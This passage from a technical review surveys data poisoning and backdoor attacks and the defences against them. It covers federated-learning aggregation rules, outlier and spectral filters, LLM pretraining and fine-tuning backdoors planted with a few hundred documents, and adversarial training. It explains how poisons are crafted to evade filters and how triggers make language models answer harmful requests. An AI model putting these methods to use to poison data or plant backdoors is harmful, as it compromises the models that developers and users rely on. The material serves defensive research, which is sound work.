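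Shejwalkar and colleagues call this "highly robust", but elsewhere in the same paper they argue that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would matter commercially and could go unnoticed for a long time. By that standard, losing ten points on FEMNIST is serious. The loss is also remarkable given how rarely the attacker takes part. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are Byzantine, one appears in about one round in 200.

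The evidence is stronger for defences that need little computation. With robust rules, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the clients. A norm bound did as well as the more elaborate rules. Under this bound, the server shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, keeps its direction and then takes the mean. Servers can enforce such a limit on encrypted updates too, as a later section explains. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

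Some elaborate rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. With 1,000 clients holding different kinds of data from CIFAR-10, the plain mean, the trimmed mean and the norm bound all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy. MultiKrum reached 86.2, the median 84.2 and Bulyan 81.1, but Krum reached only 46.9. An operator who chose Krum as a precaution would lose far more accuracy than the plain mean lost under any attack in the previous table.

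The argument about numbers is weaker for small systems, because one compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that forged updates are unlikely in such groups, since the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. They also found poisoned data completely ineffective in this setting. However, they studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results don't show how many clients an attacker needs to plant a backdoor.

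### When the plain mean does better

The plain mean can even beat the robust rules if the attacker only changes labels. Peng, Li and Ling showed this for federated learning with a server, provided the clients' data differ enough. A client with false labels still follows the training procedure, which limits how far its update can stray. Averaging then dilutes the error, so if 10 per cent of the clients have false labels, the mean moves by only a tenth of the distance between their average update and the honest clients' average.

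Robust rules can do more harm than this by removing unusual honest updates, like those of the rare-disease hospital in the previous section. If only one of ten clients has pictures of the digit 3, the trimmed mean will tend to discard that client's values for the weights used to recognise a 3, so the model has trouble learning the digit.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to training without a server. Each client exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives using either a robust rule or a weighted mean. The network's layout affects the error of the robust rules but, according to the paper's analysis, not that of the weighted mean.

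When connections are sparse, corrupted clients can make up a small share of the network but a large share of the models that one client combines. Suppose one client in ten has false labels. A client with only two neighbours, one of them corrupted, combines three models including its own, so a third of them are bad. The weighted mean can do better than robust rules in such cases if the data differ enough. It can also do better when the honest clients are connected to each other only through corrupted ones.

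Peng and colleagues illustrated this with ten clients, each holding one of the ten MNIST digits. One client reversed its labels, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on. They compared the weighted mean with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, on two network layouts. The weighted mean remained accurate on both layouts, but all five robust rules were much less accurate on one of them.

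The proof assumes that poisoned updates stay within a fixed distance of the honest average. A client that can forge its update can break this assumption, so the finding doesn't make the mean a good general defence. It is most useful where operators expect mislabelled data but have good reason to trust the software on the clients.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

One argument that large attacks are unrealistic is that so many devices would be hard to coordinate. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) examines whether an attack can work if the compromised clients never communicate. It considers malware that spreads through malicious apps or software updates and then acts alone on each phone. The malware uses only the phone's own data and training code, along with the series of global models that the server sends. It doesn't know the aggregation rule or any other client's update.

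Each copy of the malware uses the changes in the global model from round to round to estimate roughly how large an honest update should be, and this estimate was enough for the attack to work. Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, usually with 20 per cent of clients compromised and with similar data on every client. The table shows by how many percentage points the more effective version of the attack reduced accuracy on two datasets. The FLAME filter groups similar updates into clusters, and FreqFed compares their frequency patterns. FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset on the server to compute its own update, and limits the influence of clients whose updates point in a different direction.

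| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 29.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

On MNIST, the newer filters FLAME and FreqFed protected the model hardly better than the plain mean did, while the older rules limited the loss to about 15 points at most. FLAME, FreqFed and three other defences failed on MNIST even when only 5 per cent of clients were compromised.

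FLTrust was the most reliable defence, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the server can obtain trusted data. These data have to be representative. When one class was heavily over-represented, accuracy on Purchase fell from about 74 to 62 per cent. Federated learning also exists largely because the server isn't supposed to hold such data. Where the server has no trusted data, Mouri and colleagues recommend MultiKrum, provided fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious.

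They explicitly reject the view they attribute to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that the plain mean is enough for real systems. Their experiments weaken one part of that argument, since attackers evidently don't need to coordinate, but don't show that anyone can infect 20 per cent of the clients. Even the smallest share in their MNIST tests, 1 per cent, is a hundred times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates. The dispute is mainly about how far malware could spread among a real system's clients, which neither paper measured.

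### Filters published in 2026

Some of the latest filters give the server a trusted reference to compare updates with. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small vetted dataset on the server, as FLTrust does. The method corrects suspicious updates instead of discarding them, pulling each one more strongly towards the direction of the server's own update the more the two directions differ. Xiao and colleagues claim that training still converges when malicious clients are more common than earlier proofs allow, and that the method outperforms FLTrust when clients' data differ greatly. The attacks the paper describes, such as reversing an update or flipping labels, all predate the defence.

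*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need trusted data, but it needs at least two clients that are known to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between updates as possible, and looks for dense clusters. It uses the known honest clients to identify which cluster to keep. It then generates artificial points around that cluster to reconnect it with honest clients that a filter might otherwise discard because their data is unusual.

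This method is meant to stop attackers who behave well in some rounds to gain trust and cheat in others. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperforms other methods whether malicious clients are few or many. But the attackers they consider don't know the aggregation rule, so they can't design updates to defeat it. An attacker who did know it might spread a harmful change over many directions in which honest clients vary little. Much of that change could then go undetected because the server reduces each update to two numbers.

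The compression-based filter by Shome and Eiers, described in the previous section, needs neither trusted data nor trusted clients. It works only if harmful updates compress differently from honest ones. Shome and Eiers acknowledge that a small enough change would be hard to detect, but argue that it would probably do little damage. This is plausible for a single round but less reassuring over a whole training run, where small errors can build up, as the seven-client example shows.

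Their comparison covers six attacks, including the one by Baruch and colleagues, but not XFED. The results show that testing against a single attack can mislead. On the clothing images, a model trained with Krum reached 89 per cent accuracy under the Baruch attack, but only 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, under two others designed to keep false updates close to honest ones. With the new filter, accuracy stayed above 82 per cent under all six attacks.

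Shome and Eiers also let one attack adapt to their defence. The attack pushes against the average honest update. The adapted version tried different strengths and used whichever did the most damage after filtering. Adapting made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Purchase. On the clothing images, it lowered accuracy more noticeably, and the malicious clients' share of the total weight occasionally jumped, though it stayed below the 36 per cent they would have had in a plain mean. The direction was fixed in advance, so the attacker could choose only the strength. An attacker who could also search for directions that compress like honest updates would test the filter's main assumption much harder.

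## Can poisoned examples be removed from the training data as outliers?

The filters described so far compare updates, because a federated server never sees the examples behind them. A developer who gathers the training data in one place can inspect the examples directly and use their labels to compare each one with others of the same class. The developer can also filter the dataset once, instead of filtering updates in every round. Inspecting examples can catch poison that is hard to detect in an update, where the effect of one poisoned photograph may be mixed with that of the client's 999 others. The difficulty is the number of examples, which can reach millions, whereas a federated round may involve 100 updates.

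### Poisoned data and forged updates

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in some systems, an attacker who can only supply examples can produce the same final models as one who can forge updates, even though the second attacker has more freedom, as the first section explained.

Their result concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client trains its own model and the server maintains a shared one. A penalty on the distance between each client's model and the shared model keeps them close. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the shared model becomes the mean of the clients' models.

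Suppose nine honest clients each have a model with a single weight of 1, and a tenth client wants to bring the shared weight to −5. It can forge updates that imply a weight of −59 for its own model, or it can invent random inputs, label each input *x* with −59*x*, and follow the training procedure faithfully. With enough of these examples, its own model learns a weight close to −59 and the shared weight approaches −5. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the general proof in much the same way, as working backwards from the desired model and using that model to label random inputs.

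By the theorem, if forged updates that settle down over time can bring the shared model to a given target model, some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the reverse also holds. The theorem requires that a client with enough data always ends up with the model its data describe, whatever the other clients send. It also requires a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley for gradient descent to find. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover deep neural networks because their losses aren't convex.

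Where it does apply, the impossibility results for forged updates also hold for poisoned data. One of these results is that every robust rule becomes weaker as honest clients differ more from each other. Poisoned data are also harder to challenge, because the attacker can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly.

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that penalising the plain distance instead of its square is a simple protection in their setting. Each client's model can then pull the shared model only up to a fixed strength, so a weight of −59 pulls no harder than a weight of 0. This is closely related to replacing the mean with a median.

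### Removing examples far from the centre of their class

In the late 2010s, researchers studied filters for examples mostly on small datasets and simple classifiers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed one that works on two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. It represents each example as a list of numbers and proceeds as follows:

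1. It averages the examples in each class to find the centre of that class.
2. It discards every example that lies farther than a chosen distance from the centre of its own class.
3. It draws a line through the two centres, measures each example's position along it, and discards examples that lie too far from their own centre in that direction.
4. It trains a linear classifier, which gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the results, on the examples that remain.

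The third step matters because the classes separate best along the line between their centres. An example can be at a normal distance from its class's centre and still lie on the wrong side.

Testing such a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack, so Steinhardt and colleagues worked out a limit on the damage from any attack. They assume *n* clean examples and an attacker who knows all of them, knows the filter, and adds ε*n* poisoned ones. For any choice of weights θ, they calculate

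U(θ) = average loss on the clean examples + ε × highest loss of any example that passes the filter

The second term is the most loss the attacker can add at the weights θ, using many copies of the most harmful example. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned examples together, so that total can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The loss on the clean examples is part of that total, so it can't exceed U(θ) either. If some weights have an average clean loss of 0.05, and no example that passes the filter has a loss above 1 under those weights, then 3 per cent of poison can't push the trained model's clean loss above 0.08.

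The limit is approximate because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the loss on the clean training examples is close to the loss on new examples, which requires enough data. The second is that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that make a real difference to the model, since the calculation includes all of them. A developer needs clean data to calculate the limit, so it can help in choosing a filter but can't certify a dataset that may already be poisoned.

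The results differed greatly between datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centres, which it would have to estimate in practice. The filter worked well on two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish. Even when the poisoned examples amounted to 30 per cent of the clean ones, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4 per cent, and the calculated limits on the error were 7 and 10 per cent. On film reviews from the website IMDB, 3 per cent of poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so an attacker has many ways to change an example without moving it far from the centre.

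When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the image datasets remained safe with up to 5 per cent poison. With 30 per cent poison, the error on the handwritten digits reached 40 per cent. The attack moved the estimated centres, which turned the line between them, so the filter kept examples it would otherwise have discarded.

### Poison designed to pass

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five filters, including the two distance tests. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. The filters stopped all the older attacks they tested, but three new attacks got through. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data, only about 124 emails in the Enron collection, raised the error from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews.

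The attacks place their poisoned examples close together. One of the filters discards examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away, so six copies of the same example pass because each has the other five nearby. Krum avoids this problem in federated learning because it counts more neighbours than the Byzantine clients can supply by themselves.

Another filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that the model fits badly. To get past it, the attacker chooses a set of bad weights, then looks for poisoned examples that those weights fit well. If the attack works, the trained model has roughly those weights, so it fits the poisoned examples well and the filter keeps them.

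The attacker in these experiments had a large advantage because it knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. One of the attacks had no appreciable effect on the handwritten digits, which is consistent with the earlier limit. But the results on text show that a filter can stop every published attack and still fail against one designed to evade it, as the aggregation rules did in the previous section.

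### Spectral signatures

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang measured overall test error in their experiments. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for backdoors instead, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For example, their attacker takes pictures of aeroplanes, adds a small coloured mark to each and labels them "bird". The trained network then recognises ordinary aeroplanes but classifies any aeroplane with the mark as a bird.

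Compared pixel by pixel, the poisoned pictures don't stand out from the others in their class. But a neural network turns each picture into a series of intermediate results, and the later ones reflect what the network uses to choose a label. Since the mark alone is enough to predict "bird", training strengthens its effect on these results. The method uses them as follows:

1. The developer trains a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
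2. For each class, the developer collects the intermediate results from one of the last layers, one vector per example, and subtracts their average.
3. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Each example's score is the square of its vector's length along that direction.
5. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples, and trains a new network from scratch.

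This worked very well on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. With 250 or 500 poisoned pictures in one class, the mark usually produced the wrong label in more than 90 per cent of tests. After the removal, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one experiment, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained after filtering, but the mark's success rate still fell from 74 to 2 per cent. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, which made the clean examples more varied.

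If the honest and poisoned vectors each have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and a share ε of the class is poisoned, the method reliably separates the two groups when their averages are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. Below this distance, it should become less reliable. The distance is 7.7σ when 10 per cent of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1 per cent is. It is larger for a smaller share of poison because the poison then contributes less to the overall variation.

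*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Tran's spectral signatures method against poisoned pictures that the network represented much like clean ones. The method flagged 135 of 800 pictures, but for most pairs of categories it found none of the 100 poisoned ones, even though the experimenters specified which class to search. Koh and colleagues tested a filter based on singular value decomposition, but it removes examples that lie far from the main directions of variation, so their result doesn't test Tran's method. Researchers are still adapting spectral signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models that process computer code.

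### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Language models learn from far more data than anyone can read. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken largely from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of this text to poison the model, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents.

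In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

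The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained model to a purpose. The trigger made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

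The experiments stop at models with 13 billion weights, so they don't settle how dangerous this is for the largest models. A filter that detects random text could probably catch these documents, though an attacker could choose a behaviour that needs less conspicuous ones. The finding about the number of poisoned documents is more worrying, because it means collecting more clean data doesn't make a backdoor much harder to plant.

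It also shows why the limit calculated by Steinhardt and colleagues would give little reassurance here, even if it applied to neural networks. For the largest model, ε is about one in 600,000. Even if the model had a loss of 20 on every poisoned token, several times a normal value, the poison would add only about 0.00003 to the limit on the average loss. The limit would be correct, since the model does predict ordinary text as well as a clean one. But ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the average loss would hardly change even if the backdoor worked every time. Adding clean data would make ε smaller and the limit tighter without making the attack less effective.

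The condition for spectral signatures is hard to meet when poisoned examples are rare. If one in 600,000 training examples were poisoned, the poisoned examples would have to lie about 1,900σ from the honest ones before the theorem guaranteed anything.

### Poison that doesn't stand out

Some poisoned datasets contain no examples that a filter can identify. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports an attack on fine-tuning data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including spectral signatures and filters designed with full knowledge of how the attack worked. Even when another language model paraphrased every example, the model trained on the result still acquired the preference the attack was designed to plant.

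This is strong evidence against relying on data filters alone, but the conditions differ from those in the pretraining experiments. Most of the fine-tuning datasets were entirely poisoned, so a filter had no clean majority to compare the examples with. The attack's success also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number, so an attacker would need to supply much of the dataset. This is plausible when a developer takes a whole dataset from one outside source. Draganov and colleagues recommend also examining the model's internal workings and auditing its behaviour after training. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a password.

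*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) describes such an audit. It compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, and needs no access to the training data. The auditor runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. Fine-tuning on honest data also changes predictions, so the auditor then samples answers and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original model's. Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 models, with as few as ten poisoned examples among 1,000 honest ones. The audit detected strong attacks better than weak ones and raised few false alarms on clean models. But the poisoned task has to be on the auditor's list, and a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger would probably not appear in the sampled answers. A later section describes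 backdoors that no test of a finished model can find.

### Rewriting the data

A developer who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them before training. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) do this with a second language model in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, they find the most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones, then prompt the second model to write a safe version of the example using those texts. The rewriting is meant to remove the trigger, the harmful answer or both.

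They tested five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table shows how often a prompt with the trigger still produced a harmful answer, averaged over all attacks and models. The running times are for one attack on an 8-billion-weight model and include rewriting, fine-tuning and testing.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 4.68 |
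| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7 | 6.48 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2 | 5.34 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0 | 6.43 |
| CROW (changes the fine-tuning procedure) | 68.6 | 9.15 |
| CleanGen (checks tokens as the finished model writes) | 49.0 | 33.67 |

Rewriting with harmless examples added 38.5 per cent to the running time and more than halved the attack's success rate. That is a better trade-off than the alternatives offer, especially CleanGen, which slows the model down every time someone uses it. But an attacker whose trigger works in 31 per cent of attempts can try again, and on one of the four models the rate was still 45 per cent.

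Rewriting would also take up a larger share of the total time in pretraining with a single pass through the data. These models made five passes through the fine-tuning data, which was rewritten only once. In pretraining, a second model would have to rewrite hundreds of billions of tokens. The method also depends on a trustworthy collection of harmless texts. Halloran and Bhatt didn't test it on Phantom Transfer, where paraphrasing failed.

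### The price of false alarms

Every filter in this section discards honest examples too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the developer doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the spectral method removes examples from all ten. If the developer allows for 500 poisoned pictures, the method removes 750 per class, or 7,500 of 50,500, and at least 7,000 of these are honest. The networks still reached their usual accuracy of 92 to 93 per cent, so most of the lost pictures evidently weren't needed. However, average accuracy might barely change if the method removed a rare kind of picture, and it is more likely to remove unusual members of a class.

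Even a very accurate filter for pretraining data would discard far more clean text than poisoned text. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the largest model's training data contain about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly discards one clean document in 1,000 would lose about 155,000 of them to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. An outlier filter's mistakes are likely to be concentrated in material that is already rare, such as text in minority languages, unusual dialects or descriptions of rare diseases. Losing 0.1 per cent of the text at random would hardly matter, but an outlier filter might discard most of the training text on some subjects.

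Rewriting examples instead of deleting them may still cause a milder form of the same problem, because it makes unusual examples more like the most similar texts in a standard collection. Halloran and Bhatt report no loss on common language tasks, but these tasks are unlikely to show whether performance on rare material has dropped.

In some applications, no one can say which examples are errors. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of moderating hate speech, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive. Removing the minority's answers as outliers makes the data more consistent, but the researchers consider it unethical to ignore the people who hold that view. An attacker can also present poisoned examples as a sincere minority opinion, and it may be impossible to tell from the examples alone whether they are sincere.

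## Does training on adversarial inputs protect against corrupted training?

Adversarial training keeps every example in the dataset, including any poisoned ones. It changes the training objective so that the model has to give the right answer for each example and for every slightly altered version of it. Researchers developed the method to defend against inputs altered at test time, but under certain conditions it also limits the damage from poisoned data.

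### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x an input, y its label, L the loss and δ an alteration added to the input. ε limits the size of δ, whereas in the previous section it was the share of poisoned examples. For images, ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any one pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255 of the full brightness range, or about 3 per cent. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful alteration within the limit, and the outer minimum is the lowest value of that loss over all choices of weights.

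One training step goes as follows:

1. The computer draws a batch of examples and gives each a small random alteration within the limit.
2. Keeping the weights fixed, it works out how the loss would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, the computer moves it back to the limit.
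4. It repeats the second and third steps *k* times in all.
5. It works out the gradient for the weights on the altered inputs, with their original labels, and updates the weights as in ordinary training.

Suppose a linear classifier computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The input (0.4, 0.2) has a score of 0.2. If each input value can change by at most 0.1, the most harmful change lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.5 and changes the answer to "no". In general, if the limit is ε, the score can fall by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore discourages a model from relying on many weak signals.

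### Altered inputs from other models

For a linear classifier, a single step of size ε finds the worst alteration exactly. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so a single step only approximates it. But a single step requires little computation, which made it attractive for large datasets.

Tramèr and colleagues found that single-step training can produce a model whose loss surface curves sharply near the training examples, so that the gradient no longer points towards harmful alterations. The alterations used in training then become weak, so the training loss is low and the model looks more robust than it is. An attacker can still succeed by taking a small random step before computing the gradient, or by computing the alteration on a different, undefended model. The second method works because an alteration that misleads one model often misleads others.

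Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed as a remedy, adds inputs altered using other models to the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes a version in which the developer first trains three other classifiers, computes a single-step alteration of each example on each of them, and then trains the new model on the results. Changes to the new model's own loss surface can't weaken these alterations. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) aimed to avoid the extra training that the other models require.

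One of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences against adversarial attacks. That competition also concerned attacks on finished models. The finding about single-step training still matters for poisoned data, because the guarantee described next depends on the worst-case loss, and a search that finds only weak alterations underestimates that loss.

### Why the method can work against poisoned data

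In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who makes small changes to correctly labelled training examples to ruin the model's accuracy. Filters are of little use against this attack because the labels are right, the pictures look normal to a person, and if the attacker has altered all of them, no clean majority remains for comparison.

Suppose a pixel in a clean picture has the value 0.50 and the attacker, who may change it by up to 0.03, raises it to 0.53. A defender with the same limit searches all values between 0.50 and 0.56, which include the original. The same holds for every pixel, so the clean picture is one of the versions the defender considers. The worst loss among those versions must be at least as high as the loss on the clean picture. Averaging over all examples gives the theorem of Tao and colleagues, which holds for any classifier:

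average loss on the clean data ≤ average worst-case loss on the poisoned data

Adversarial training reduces the right-hand side of the inequality, which is an upper bound on the loss that matters, without anyone having to find the poison. If the defender's limit were only 0.02, the search would cover 0.51 to 0.55 and miss the original value, so the inequality could fail.

The theorem applies only if every poisoned example is a clean example changed by no more than the defender's limit, with its label kept. These conditions fit an attacker who makes small changes to an existing dataset, but not one who contributes their own examples. The relabelled aeroplanes in the previous section break the condition on labels, and the gibberish documents have no clean originals.

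Even when both conditions hold, the right-hand side may be large. Like the earlier limits on average loss, the theorem doesn't rule out a backdoor or the targeted misclassification of a single picture.

Tao and colleagues use a simple statistical model to explain the defence. Each example has one strong signal, which averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak signals, which average +0.01 and −0.01. All the signals have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak signals, the best classifier is right about 92 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each signal by 0.02 can reverse all the weak ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way then learns the reversed signals, which cancel out the strong signal on clean data, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A classifier trained adversarially with a limit of 0.02 ignores the weak signals, because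 alterations of that size can reverse them. It uses only the strong signal and is right 84 per cent of the time, which is better than 50 per cent but below the 92 per cent possible with the weak signals. These percentages follow from the normal distribution.

### Results on six attacks

The experiments gave similar results. Tao and colleagues poisoned the whole CIFAR-10 training set in six ways, changing pixels by at most 8/255, and used the same limit for the defence. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images.

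| How the attacker altered each picture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| Towards a wrong class | 15.7 | 84.2 |
| To make its own class easier to recognise | 61.4 | 86.7 |
| With one misleading pattern per class | 9.4 | 86.4 |
| With one helpful pattern per class | 13.6 | 83.2 |
| With one random pattern per class | 10.1 | 84.6 |
| With changes computed by a specially trained network | 15.8 | 82.8 |

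Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The random patterns are the most surprising case, since the attacker needs no model to create them and only about six seconds of computing, while the specially trained network took more than five days. A network trained on pictures with these patterns apparently learns to recognise the pattern that marks each class and ignores the picture, so it has no basis for classifying pictures without the pattern. Adding random noise during training hardly helped against most of the attacks, so the protection comes from searching for harmful alterations.

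*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a strong attack of this kind and confirmed that adversarial training defends against it. The attack alters every training picture to look like another class to a neural network, but keeps its true label. If pictures of dogs are altered to look like cats but are still labelled "dog", a network trained on them partly learns the features of cats as signs of a dog, and then mistakes real cats for dogs. Ordinary training on the altered data gave an accuracy of about 7 per cent, and adversarial training raised this to 83 per cent. The best of the six other defences tested reached only 25 per cent, and the other five reached less than 16.

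These attacks are much less effective when some of the training data are clean. When Fowl and colleagues left 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 unaltered, ordinary training reached 88.2 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training achieved less than that in experiments by Tao and colleagues, even without an attack. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran separate experiments, but it suggests that adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy only when the attacker has altered nearly all the data.

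Few attackers have that much access, but the owner of the data does. Fowl and colleagues consider social media companies that alter users' photographs before publishing them, so that outsiders can't use them to train face-recognition systems. In that case, the person using adversarial training is trying to get round a privacy measure.

### Poisons that survive adversarial training

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, designed a poison to defeat this defence. They computed the alterations on a model undergoing adversarial training, so that the alterations contained the kind of strong features that such training keeps. They also moved all the pictures in a class towards the same wrong class. When they chose a wrong class at random for each picture, the attack failed, because the model had no consistent false rule to learn.

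On CIFAR-10, with the defender's limit at 8/255, the poison reduced accuracy from 85 to 57 per cent on clean pictures and from 52 to 0.6 per cent on pictures altered at test time. The developer would have had no warning, since the model's accuracy on altered training pictures was above 95 per cent.

However, the attacker could change each pixel by 32/255, four times the defender's limit, so the theorem didn't apply. Wang and colleagues also tried other limits for the defender. The table shows the accuracy on clean test pictures in per cent.

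| Defender's limit | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.6 | 18.1 |
| 4/255 | 90.2 | 22.2 |
| 8/255 | 85.1 | 56.5 |
| 16/255 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| 32/255 | 34.5 | 32.5 |

The theorem's condition holds only in the last row. The poison does little harm there, but the model is right only about a third of the time even without it. The defender does best with a limit of 16/255, which is lower than the theorem requires, and accuracy is still 27 percentage points below that of ordinary training on clean data. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's limit and can't find the best limit from the results without some trustworthy test data. As with the earlier attacks, having some clean data helped greatly, and accuracy was 81 per cent when 20 per cent of the pictures were clean and the defender's limit was 8/255.

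A later attack, EntF, can work even when its limit is no larger than the defender's. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes EntF, which Wen and colleagues published in 2023. It alters the pictures so that different classes share features, either by pushing each picture away from the centre of its own class or by pulling it towards the centre of the nearest other class. According to the survey, this challenged a consensus that poison can do little harm to an adversarially trained model if the defender's limit is at least as large as the attacker's.

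A simple example shows why EntF doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose one number describes each picture, and that cats have the value 0 and dogs the value 1. If pictures can be altered by at most 0.4, the altered cats range from −0.4 to 0.4 and the altered dogs from 0.6 to 1.4, so a model can classify them all correctly. An attacker with the same limit moves the cats to 0.4 and the dogs to 0.6. The defender's search now covers 0 to 0.8 for cats and 0.2 to 1.0 for dogs. These ranges overlap, so no model can classify every value in both correctly. The lowest possible worst-case error is 50 per cent, which a model can achieve by labelling everything "cat". That model also mislabels half of the clean pictures, as the theorem permits.

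### Triggers beyond the limit

The theorem doesn't cover most backdoors, because the attacker changes labels or uses a trigger that exceeds ε. A four-by-four-pixel patch covers only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, but it can change each by the full brightness range, about 32 times the usual limit. A search confined to that limit can't remove the patch.

Adversarial training may even make such a backdoor stronger, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, citing 2020 experiments by Weng and colleagues. One plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on weak signals, which small alterations can reverse. A bright patch that always accompanies the same label is a strong signal, so the model may rely on it more.

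In other experiments, adversarial training did protect against corrupted data. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), with 5 per cent of the training data corrupted, the trigger worked every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. With larger shares of corrupted data, it worked at most 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training.

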